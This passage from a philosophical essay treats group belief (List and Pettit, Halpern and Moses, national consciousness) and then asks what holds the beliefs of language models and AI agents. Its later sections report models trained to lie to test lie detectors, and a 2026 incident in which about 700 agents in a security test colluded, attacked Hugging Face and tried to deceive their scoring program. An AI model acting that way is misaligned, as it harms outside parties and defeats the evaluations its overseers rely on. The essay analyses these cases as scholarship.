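Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit considered any function that takes the set of propositions each member accepts and gives the set that the group accepts. They wanted the group's set to be *complete* (for each proposition on the agenda, it includes either that proposition or its negation), *consistent* (it never includes both) and *deductively closed* (it includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from those it already includes). They also imposed three conditions on the function:

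- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of members' opinions, provided that each member's own set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members exchange opinions, so no member has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

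They proved that no function meets all these requirements if the group has at least two members and the agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q".

The table above is enough to prove it for three members. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with equal numbers of supporters get the same verdict. Members 1 and 2 accept p, Members 1 and 3 accept q, and Members 2 and 3 accept the negation of "p and q". Each of these propositions has two supporters, so the committee must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, then by deductive closure it must also accept "p and q", which contradicts the negation it has accepted. If it accepts none of them, it has not accepted the negation of "p and q", so by completeness it must accept "p and q". By deductive closure it must then accept p, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of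 the three.

For a larger committee with an odd number of members, we can add members in pairs, one of whom accepts both p and q while the other rejects both. The three propositions still have equal support. With an even number, half of the members can accept "p and q" and the other half its negation, so the committee has to accept both the conjunction and its negation, or neither.

A group can avoid the result only by giving something up. The next table shows several ways the committee could do this.

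| Requirement given up | Method | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Member 2 decides | Yes | No | No |
| Systematicity | Vote on p and q, then infer the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Accept only what all members accept | No view | No view | No view |
| Deductive closure | Keep every majority verdict | Yes | Yes | No |

The group could also give up universal domain by discussing the questions until the members can be placed in an order where the supporters of any proposition are all on one side of its opponents. If Member 3 came to reject q as well, for example, there would be such an order with Member 2 in the middle. The majority would then agree with Member 2 on every proposition, so its judgments would be consistent because Member 2's are.

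Letting the votes on p and q decide the rest requires agreement that these are the premises, and List and Pettit pointed out that people often disagree about this. A member who is surer that the treaty will fail than of either reason why it would might want to keep the vote against "p and q" and overturn one of the others. Requiring unanimity avoids that dispute but leaves many questions open. A smaller supermajority is sometimes enough for consistency. With three propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, the majority must be more than two thirds, so a committee of nine would need seven votes.

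### What the theorem implies about group minds

McCarthy's criteria for a good scheme of beliefs include consistency and the acceptance of obvious consequences. If a committee is to meet these criteria whatever its members think, and without giving any member special weight, we cannot always determine what it believes by counting the members who believe it. To that extent, the theorem counts against a summative account that ascribes to a committee whatever most of its members believe. Quinton could reply that when the majority's beliefs conflict, the committee has inconsistent beliefs, as people sometimes do.

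The committee's beliefs can still depend on its members' opinions, despite the theorem. If the committee votes on p and q and infers the rest, it accepts "p and q" exactly when a majority accepts p and a majority accepts q. Once the committee adopts this procedure, "the committee believes p and q" has truth conditions at the level of the members, although most members need not believe "p and q". The sentence is then not relatively meaningful in the strict sense.

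The theorem does not prove that committees have minds. It is a result about functions and sets of propositions, and it applies equally to an engineer combining the yes-or-no readings of three unreliable sensors. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit argued that groups that keep their judgements consistent over time, even against the votes of their members, are intentional subjects in their own right. His conclusion depends on a further premise about what it takes to have a mind, which the theorem doesn't supply.

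The result also depends on treating belief as a matter of yes or no. List and Pettit set aside how to combine degrees of confidence. If we count each "yes" in the first table as a probability of 1 and each "no" as 0, and average across the members, the committee gives p and q a probability of 2/3 each and "p and q" a probability of 1/3. These numbers are coherent, since averaging coherent sets of probabilities always gives a coherent set. The contradiction appears only when we turn every number above one half into a "yes" and every number below it into a "no".

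### Knowledge in a network of processors

Engineers who design computer networks also have reasons to ascribe knowledge to groups. They may reason that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its data packet has arrived and can discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990) observed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that formal proofs about networks nevertheless avoided mentioning knowledge, and they set out to define it.

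Halpern and Moses represent a network by the set of all its possible runs, and a *point* is a moment in one of these runs. At each point a processor has a *view*, which depends only on its history: its initial state, the messages it has sent and received, and the readings of its clock if it has one. A processor knows a fact at a point if the fact is true at every point where the processor would have the same view. The sender in the example knows that its packet has arrived because the packet has arrived at every point where the sender has received the acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses do not think this is the only correct definition, since for some purposes one might require the fact to appear explicitly in the processor's database.

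This definition applies to a single processor. For a group G and a fact φ, they distinguished several kinds of group knowledge:

- S φ: someone in G knows φ.
- E φ: everyone in G knows φ.
- C φ: φ is *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
- D φ: φ is *distributed knowledge*, which means that someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.

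These can differ, as in the case of two processors that look after the same machine. Let p be "the mains power has failed" and q be "the machine is running on its battery". Processor A monitors the mains, so it knows p. Processor B has tested the battery circuit, so it knows "if p then q", but it cannot observe the mains or tell which power source is in use. Both p and q are true. The table shows which possibilities each processor cannot rule out.

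| p | q | Open for A? | Open for B? | Open for the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True | False | Yes | No | No |
| False | True | No | Yes | No |
| False | False | No | Yes | No |

A does not know q, because it cannot rule out the second row, where q is false. B does not know q either, because it cannot rule out the fourth row, where q is also false. But between them, the processors can rule out every row except the first, where q is true. Halpern and Moses showed that a group's distributed knowledge is the same as the knowledge of a single agent with the *joint view*, which combines the views of all the members. So the pair knows q if we describe it as one agent with the joint view, but not if we describe it as two processors and say that a group knows something only when some member does.

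The truth value of "the pair knows q" therefore depends on the level we choose, since the sentence is true on one definition of group knowledge and false on the other. Halpern and Moses stated both definitions in the same language of runs and views, and the sentence has a definite truth value once we specify which one we mean. The sentence is ambiguous, and we don't need relative meaning to explain it.

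The definitions lead us to expect different behaviour. A single computer that knew it was on battery power might dim its screen to save energy. Our pair will not, because neither processor has the information it needs. McCarthy's criterion is that a system does what it believes will achieve its goals, so distributed knowledge is a poor candidate for the pair's beliefs until the processors communicate. Suppose A sends B the message that p is true, and B works out q and sends it back. If both messages arrive and the power stays off, the pair's knowledge of q changes as follows.

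| | Distributed | Someone knows | Everyone knows | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | Yes | No | No | No |
| After A's message arrives | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| After B's reply arrives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Halpern and Moses gave deadlock as a practical example. Each of several processors might be waiting for the next one in a ring. No processor can detect this from its own information alone, but their combined information implies it. A program that detects deadlock turns distributed knowledge into knowledge that some processor has. In a machine whose processors know only what is in a memory they all share, the four kinds of group knowledge coincide, and no such program is needed.

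### Common knowledge and lost messages

Halpern and Moses used an old puzzle to illustrate the difference between everyone knowing something and its being common knowledge. Several children are playing, and two of them, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except its own, so everyone knows that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows. The children's father then announces that at least one of them is muddy. Each child already knew this, but the announcement makes it common knowledge. He asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy, and they all answer no. Alice realises that Bob would have answered yes if he had seen no mud, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons in the same way, and when the father asks again, both answer yes.

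A public announcement of this kind is hard to imitate with messages that may get lost. Two generals camped on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. If General A proposes an attack at dawn, he needs to know that the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

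No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose a plan guaranteed one after k + 1 messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived, so the other general must attack even if it hasn't. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and k messages would be enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, but a joint attack without messages is impossible because B would never have heard of the plan. Halpern and Moses proved more generally that communication cannot produce common knowledge when it is not guaranteed to succeed. Each message adds at most one level of "everyone knows that everyone knows".

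This matters for Gilbert's account because she requires the members' readiness to be common knowledge. A food committee that meets in one room can satisfy this condition much as the children do. If we define common knowledge strictly, a committee that works only by unreliable e-mail cannot satisfy it, but it would be strange to conclude that the committee has no beliefs. Gilbert could require something weaker, such as one of the states that Halpern and Moses described, which networks can reach. They also showed that it may be safe to treat something as common knowledge when it is not, provided the processors will never encounter anything inconsistent with the assumption.

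### Whether a nation could be conscious

None of these accounts requires a committee or a network to have *phenomenally conscious* states, which are states, such as pain, that there is something it is like to be in. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block imagined the people of China connected by radio so that each played the part of a neuron and the whole network had the same functional organisation as a human brain. He thought it absurd that this network would be conscious. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role and not the material that plays it.

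In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) used a real nation to argue that people who think consciousness depends only on how matter is organised should accept that some groups are conscious. A materialist will probably grant that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens could be conscious even with bodies very unlike ours. Schwitzgebel imagined aliens that resemble woolly mammoths, talk about Shakespeare and have ten million tiny insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. If these aliens are conscious, a group of separate animals can form one conscious being. He then argued that the United States has the features that materialists usually consider important. It processes a great deal of information, pursues goals, responds to threats, and monitors and describes itself, for example through its census.

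In part of his argument, Schwitzgebel compared the number of connections in a human brain with the amount of information that people in the United States receive from one another. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, or 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and each eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If we count one eye per person and treat one three-hundredth of the stimulation of these cells as information from other people, we again get 10¹⁴. He conceded that quantity is not enough, since a huge but simple download would not be conscious. The figures are an answer only to the objection that a nation's members exchange too little information.

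Some of the replies rely on the claim that one conscious being cannot contain others. Hilary Putnam stipulated in 1965 that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can separately feel pain. Block answered that, under this rule, you would lose consciousness if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, even if you behaved and talked exactly as before. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi holds that when one system that integrates information contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. Schwitzgebel objected that a large enough election might then make every voter unconscious, and that a single postal ballot might trigger the change.

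Other critics looked for something that the United States lacks. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities may come mainly from those of its citizens and only slightly from how they interact. Schwitzgebel answered that parts of a rabbit's visual system may likewise do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before they pass the result to the rest of the animal. Fred Dretske thought that a nation's representations are merely conventional because they depend on the conscious states of others, as a column of mercury represents temperature only because people use it that way. But a nation's citizens are part of it, unlike a thermometer's users.

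Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposed a narrower principle, that a group cannot be conscious if it contains conscious members who stand in a certain functional relation to the whole. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replied that the principle seemed ad hoc and might not exclude all existing groups. It would also make a group's consciousness depend on details of how its members work internally, which he found counterintuitive.

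Dennett's objection to Schwitzgebel is closest to McCarthy's concerns. Dennett suggested that ascribing consciousness to the United States is more misleading than false, because it invites us to assume that the country is more like a person than it is. Schwitzgebel answered that we can ascribe consciousness to a nation without making such assumptions, for instance that its anger feels anything like ours. This answer works well for belief, because we can specify which predictions we want from "the United States disapproves" and ignore the rest. It works less well for consciousness, because whether there is something it is like to be the United States does not seem to depend on which predictions anyone wants to make. If the country is conscious, that is as true for the Afghan as for the policy analyst. The claim that it is conscious may be false or impossible to check, but it is a poor candidate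 for relative meaning.

### What people are willing to say about corporations

In experiments published in 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about the mental states of an imaginary company, Acme Corporation, on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). People readily accepted sentences about what Acme believed or intended, but not about what it felt. Knobe concluded in Scientific American that people apply some psychological concepts to corporations but do not think corporations might be phenomenally conscious.

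Knobe and Prinz found that the sentence saying Acme was "experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising" was rated higher than they had expected. In a follow-up, they gave some people this sentence and others a version with "feeling" in place of "experiencing". The average ratings were 2.9 for "experiencing" and 3.9 for "feeling", or 3.5 overall, and they suggested that the original result might have been high by chance. But "feeling" raised the rating, whereas one would expect it to lower the rating if people object to corporations having feelings.

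Later results were mixed. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found the same general pattern in Hong Kong, although the difference between ascriptions to groups and to individuals was smaller there than in the United States. Studies with stricter designs did not reproduce the original contrast. Sytsma and Machery criticised comparisons of corporations with people because the two differ in how they behave and how their parts work together, as well as in whether they have a body. They argued that experimenters should describe things that behave and function alike to find out whether people ascribe feelings only to a certain kind of thing.

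It is also unclear whether people who reject "Acme feels regret" have consciousness in mind. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, points out that English has no everyday word for phenomenal consciousness, so experimenters have to ask about particular states and see whether people group them as philosophers do, which they often do not. In one study, Reuter and Sytsma described soldiers who are badly injured in battle but feel no pain until the fighting ends. Of the participants, 70.2 per cent thought that an injured soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it. Someone who thinks this could also say that Acme regrets a decision but does not feel regret, without treating corporations differently from people.

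In *Thinking Things and Feeling Things* (2013), Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols argued that people often take sentences about a group's mental states to be about its members. If so, a person who gives "Acme believes its rivals are in trouble" a 7 may mean only that the people who run Acme believe it, much as Quinton thought. The rating is then no evidence that the person thinks the company has a mind.

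## Language models and collections of AI agents

A sentence about what an AI system believes can be as unclear as one about what Acme believes. Suppose a railway company has a chatbot called Max on its website, and a passenger tells a friend, "The model believes the 8.15 is late." Max runs on a *large language model*, a trained network that takes a text and gives a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The passenger could mean at least five different things by "the model".

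| Possible bearer | Evidence that it believes the 8.15 is late | How well a scheme of beliefs fits |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | It gives the same answer in nearly every conversation, and some internal state tracks the answer | Well for lasting facts, badly for today's trains |
| One running copy in one conversation | Its answers change after the passenger pastes in a notice about the delay | Well, but only while the conversation lasts |
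| The character, Max | Max gives advice that makes sense only if the train is late | Well, as long as Max stays consistent |
| The product | Every passenger gets the same answer once staff update the timetable | Well for what the timetable covers, badly for what single passengers have told it |
| A group of cooperating agents | One agent reads the notice, and others rebook passengers as a result | Depends on whether the information reaches the agents that act on it |

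Training fixed the network's *weights*, the numbers it calculates with, long before this morning, and they don't change while passengers use it. McCarthy's criteria require beliefs to change in response to observations and messages. We can therefore ascribe lasting beliefs to the network, such as the belief that trains run on rails, but hardly any about the 8.15 train.

These bearers do not form a series of finer and coarser descriptions. A product may switch between networks, one network may serve several products, and Max may appear in thousands of conversations at once. So the passenger's sentence is largely ambiguous in the ordinary way, and he can clear it up by saying which bearer he meant. His choice affects what his friend should expect. If he told Max about the delay himself, only that conversation contains the information, and his friend will get a different answer in a new one.

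### Looking for beliefs inside the network

As a network processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token at each layer. A *probe* is a small separate program that takes some of these activations, but not the sentence itself, and estimates whether the network represents the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compared this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

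Researchers had tried two ways of training such probes. Azaria and Mitchell used sentences that they had labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues used no labels, and required only that a probe treat a sentence and its negation as opposites. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that sets both to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

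Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both methods failed in very basic ways. They tested LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta (*Still no lie detector for LLMs*). Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negations. On a set of common facts, the accuracy of the probes fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when negated sentences were included, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

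The second method has a problem that better data alone would not solve. Suppose a probe tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence. It might give 0.9 to "The Earth is round" and 0.1 to "The Earth is not round", and so score 0.01, the same as a probe that tracks truth. The same goes for a probe that tracks any other property reversed by negation. Herrmann and Levinstein gave "true and easy to verify online" as another property that a probe might track by mistake.

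*Truth is Universal* offers an explanation for the trouble with negation. It describes two directions in a language model's activations. True sentences differ from false ones in the same way along the first direction whether or not they contain a negation, but negation reverses the difference along the second.

| Sentence | Along the first direction | Along the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
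| "Paris is in Spain" (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| "Paris is not in Spain" (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained on only the first two sentences can rely on the sum, which fails to separate the last two, so training on all four forces it to use the first direction. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 per cent. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not all models have a consistent direction for truth, but that more capable models represent it more strongly, especially with negation. The failure of 2023 therefore came partly from the training sentences and perhaps from the model. It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks a property like popularity or ease of checking, because researchers can test it only on sentences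 whose truth is settled.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein wanted to know what a representation must be like before we call it a belief. They proposed four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the beliefs we read off are mostly true on subjects where we expect the network to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: they are roughly consistent, extend to combinations such as "p and q", and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence.
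- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading them works for the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and other subjects.
- *Use*: the network relies on the representation in working out what to produce.

They looked inside the network because the usual ways of measuring human belief do not work for language models. An economist can pay a forecaster 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if an event happens and 1 − x² if it does not, where x is the forecaster's stated probability. A forecaster who wants money does best by stating their real probability. Nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But a researcher can see and alter every activation, and start each test from the same state. To test whether the model uses a supposed direction of truth, for instance, a researcher can shift the activations along it and check whether the answers change accordingly.

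Coherence and use resemble McCarthy's criteria about consistency and action. Accuracy is new, since he wanted a scheme to match what the machine would believe, true or not. Herrmann and Levinstein defended accuracy as a starting point, arguing that true beliefs help to explain why a network succeeds, and that it is easier to test whether a belief is true than whether it is reasonable. This makes sense if the bearer of the beliefs is the network, but the accuracy criterion can go wrong for a character. If the company has Max play a Victorian stationmaster who thinks that high speeds suffocate passengers, a scheme that gives Max only true beliefs about speed is a bad one.

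### What lies reveal about the bearer

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector for language models has to measure belief in some form. *Did You Lie?*, a study described on the website of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested four detectors. One reads the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before answering. Another uses the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and the other two are probes. In tests where the researchers instructed models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. These tests covered 31 *open-weight* models (those whose weights anyone can download), with between 2 billion and 1 trillion weights.

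The researchers also trained 13 models to lie without being told to. They used the chain of thought to verify the belief each model was hiding, and checked that the models also lied on tasks outside their training. Both probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on these models. *Did You Lie?* concludes that existing detectors cannot support high-confidence claims that a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

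This drop has at least two possible explanations. The probes may have tracked something like "the instructions call for a falsehood", which is absent when nobody gives such an instruction. Or the trained models may hold the same beliefs in a form that the probes cannot detect. The comparison favours the detector that uses the chain of thought, because the researchers also used the chain of thought to verify the beliefs.

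Asking a model directly whether its statements are truthful detects lies about as well as more elaborate methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had models classify their own statements as truthful or not and reported an average AUROC of 0.82, meaning that the models' ratings put a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen truthful statement in the right order about 82 per cent of the time. The lies included some that researchers had trained the models to tell, but not to defend when questioned. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors.

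The instructed lies are the most informative cases for the question of which system holds a belief. Suppose the company tells Max to say that every train is on time, and Max says so about the 8.15. If a probe then classifies the statement as false, we have evidence of a belief that Max does not express. The probe's result is compatible with ascribing that belief either to Max, as a dishonest clerk, or to the network that is playing him.

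### How a network represents its characters

Researchers have also looked for characters in models' activations. *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) compared the activations of several models as they played many different characters. The default assistant lay towards one end of the direction along which the characters differed most. Pushing the activations away from that end made the models more likely to take on another identity, and pushing them towards it made this less likely.

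Another study from early 2026, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, bears more directly on belief. If a conversation leads the model into a different role, a statement that the network represented as factual at the start may be represented as non-factual by the end. A probe for truth may therefore detect what is true according to the current character, and a high score in ordinary conversations would not rule this out. The subtitle of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also mentions role play as a source of failures.

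This work gives some support to "Max believes it", because part of what we would ascribe to Max corresponds to a state in the network that researchers can measure and change. But a network can represent a character that has no beliefs. A novelist's brain must somehow distinguish her detective from her villain, and we would not infer from this that either character has beliefs.

### Role play and the thing a user talks to

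In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued for treating a chatbot as a performer. They used the example of twenty questions, in which a chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions, and finally names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. In that case, "it is thinking of a teapot" was never true before the end, although "it is thinking of some object" seemed to explain its answers. They suggested that such a system maintains many possible characters, rather than playing a single definite one, and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. Shanahan later considered future robots that might role-play a distribution of characters at once.

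The example depends on the product's software as well as on the network. If the software has the chatbot write "teapot" in private notes and supplies those notes with every later question, regenerating the last reply will normally produce "teapot" again. The record of the conversation then gives "It is thinking of a teapot" the kind of support we would want.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argued that we can understand language models as *quasi-agents* with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, whether or not it has a mind. He considered several candidates for the quasi-agent, including the abstract model and a *hardware instance* (a copy running on particular machines). He preferred a virtual entity bound to a *thread*, the remembered sequence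 of one conversation.

It is easier to ascribe beliefs to each of Max's threads than to the network or its machines. One passenger may have convinced Max that the 8.15 is late and another that it is on time, so a single set of beliefs for the network would be inconsistent. Ascribing beliefs to each machine works no better, because one machine can serve both passengers and the next reply may come from a different one. Within each thread, the beliefs are consistent and change as messages arrive.

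A thread is still different from a character. If a passenger asks Max to talk like a pirate who has never seen a train, the thread continues but the character changes. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complained that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out how it appears to the person having the conversation. The passenger may well feel that someone else has replaced Max.

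Others deny that a chatbot user is talking to any entity. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, called the idea a category error. Jonathan Birch gave a more detailed argument in 2025, which *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes and disputes. A conversation with ten replies may involve ten copies of a model in ten data centres. Many models also send different inputs to different sub-networks. Only the text of the conversation links one step with the next, and Birch held that this is not the kind of continuity that makes someone the same person over time. He therefore regards the companion who seems present throughout as an illusion.

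Birch compared the situation to a doctor who takes over a patient from a colleague by reading the notes. Keeling and Street accepted that the notes do not make two doctors one person, but replied that copies of a network have all the same dispositions, so a better comparison would be a second doctor who is an exact duplicate of the first, memories included. They conceded that this does not cover a conversation that moves between different models, or takes different routes through one model. The concession about routes may be unnecessary. Models of this kind usually choose among their sub-networks afresh for every token, so even a single sentence from Max takes many routes.

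### Two players and two characters

Keeling and Street's main reply was that a character emerges in the exchange between user and model, as each predicts what the other will do, and is not inside any network. They held that a character can have real beliefs and desires if ascribing them is essential for predicting the exchange efficiently. They relied on Dennett's account of real patterns without arguing that it is correct, and they took no position on whether characters are conscious.

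Keeling and Street tested their view on a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who snaps at bards, and Callum plays Cadenza, a bard who answers every question with a treatise on the meaning of life. We can predict much of the game by ascribing beliefs and desires to the Queen and Cadenza, and hardly any of it from the players' neurons. Keeling and Street counted only two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, because these explain the game more simply and more robustly, although predictive success alone would give us four. For example, if Roberta's phone rings, she will answer it, and we couldn't predict that from the beliefs and desires of the Queen, who has no phone.

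They argued that no such simpler account is available for a conversation with a chatbot. They rejected the suggestion that the user is pretending, like the castaway in the film *Cast Away* who talks to a volleyball. The volleyball contributes nothing, whereas nobody could predict Max's replies from the passenger's mind alone. They also rejected the suggestion that the language model has a mind but plays a character without one.

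The instructed lies support that last suggestion more than Keeling and Street allow. If activations often indicate that Max's statement is false while Max keeps asserting it, then part of what happens depends on something other than Max's apparent beliefs, much as the telephone call depends on Roberta. The case is weaker than Roberta's because we have independent evidence of her life away from the table, and because the probes fail in many circumstances. But as probes improve, McCarthy's criterion of economy could give us reason to ascribe beliefs to one player with many roles rather than to many separate believers.

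### Wants, and the sceptics

The choice of bearer matters even more for wants than for beliefs. Max seems to want the passenger to catch a train. The product as a whole may behave as though its goal were to sell tickets, if the company has tuned it that way. Training rewarded the network first for predicting the next token and later for replies that people rated highly, so one might suppose that it wants to predict tokens or to please people.

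Herrmann and Levinstein argued that such inferences confuse the aim of training with the means by which the trained system succeeds. Evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, and as a by-product we came to track the truth about many things. Similarly, a network trained for prediction might represent truth because doing so helps it predict. The argument also counts against the opposite inference, that a network wants to help because it was trained to give helpful replies.

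Interpretationists decide what a system wants by asking which desires best explain its behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) applied this approach to a puzzle about names. If a language model only passes on human meanings, as a photocopier does, it is hard to see how it could introduce a new name for a new thing. If it has beliefs and intentions, the puzzle disappears. They stressed that on an interpretationist view even very simple creatures can have attitudes, and made no claim about consciousness.

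Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, required more, looking for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asked whether a language model converses for the kind of reasons people have. People ask a question because they want to know the answer and believe that the other person may be able to give it.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argued that an output has a literal meaning only if it comes with intentions of a certain kind, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If so, "The 8.15 is late" has no literal meaning when it appears on Max's screen, whichever bearer we choose. A sceptic then has to explain why passengers who rely on it still tend to catch their trains, perhaps by treating the text as an instrument reading,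 which can be reliable without having the kind of meaning a sentence has. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposed that users engage in make-believe and can learn from a chatbot as they learn from fiction. He also connected his account with how we learn from scientific instruments.

Sceptics of this kind think that "Max believes the 8.15 is late" is false, or at best part of a game, whichever bearer it ascribes the belief to, so they do not need relative meaning. They disagree with the interpretationists about what it takes to have a belief at all.

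### Whose welfare could count

If any of these systems has interests, we would need to know how many subjects there are. Suppose 10,000 passengers talk to Max in one day, through one network running on 50 machines. We could count one network, 50 hardware instances or 10,000 threads. There may be one Max or 10,000, depending on whether the character in each conversation is the same individual.

The bearers also end at different times. Deleting the record of a conversation could end a thread without affecting the network. If the company replaces the network halfway through a conversation, the old network goes out of use, but on Keeling and Street's account Max may continue. A law against deleting networks would therefore not protect threads.

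A chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence on this question. If Max complains of tiredness, the complaint is at most evidence about the character Max. The company may have instructed the chatbot to complain, and the same network may at that moment be playing a tireless butler for a hotel.

How much this matters depends on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what one wants, an interpretationist who ascribes wants to Max has already ascribed some welfare to him. If welfare requires feelings, we can't count the subjects who have it by asking which ascriptions make prediction easier, just as we couldn't use that test to decide whether the United States is conscious.

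### One motive for seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested thousands of copies of its models on computer security. Each copy, or *agent*, was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seems to have been driven mainly by a wish to understand the program that would score the test, and less by a wish to steal the answers.

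That statement describes a collective act, and one could read it as a claim about what most of the participants wanted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has some evidence for this reading. It had AI agents examine the written reasoning of 100 attackers who joined in the busiest hour and tag each attacker with every motive that appeared.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
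|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to work on | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, so each agent had between three and four on average, and at least 86 agents must have had both of the first two. The AI agents also judged which motive came first. It was the scoring program for about 60 per cent of attackers and solutions or records for about 30 per cent, though METR thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

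We can therefore learn little about any one agent from METR's sentence. An agent picked at random from the 100 very probably had some interest in the scoring program, but there is about a 40 per cent chance that its main interest was something else. The sample comes from one hour and may not represent the other 600 attackers, and METR did not have time to check the tags in detail. We can learn even less about the agents that did not attack. One of them decided to stay out because it judged the activity malicious, but perhaps few of the other 500 or so refused, since over 90 per cent of the agents METR counted as active on the board at the time joined in.

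A non-summative reading fits other parts of the evidence better. The attack grew out of large joint projects to deceive the scoring program, in which some agents handed out tasks and others passed them on. Many newcomers took up a role without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. Some accepted a serious risk of failing that task to gain information for the other agents. If an agent joined because another had assigned it a job, the motive belongs more clearly to the project than to that agent.

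METR also ascribes a belief to the group, writing that "the board believed" that the scoring program would check how each agent had obtained its answer. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up this check, and agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out by a forbidden route. It is natural to infer that the board would have had no need to attack anyone if it had known this. As with the treaty, however, this counterfactual leaves open what to hold fixed, because the board could have come to know it in several ways. One agent might have posted a correction that few believed, or every agent might have started with the right information.

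Unlike a cabinet, a group of agents can be run again. An experimenter could start many copies with the same tasks, add one true sentence to their instructions and count the attacks. This would not reproduce the events of July exactly, but the argument about what to hold fixed would become a choice of which experiment to run. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

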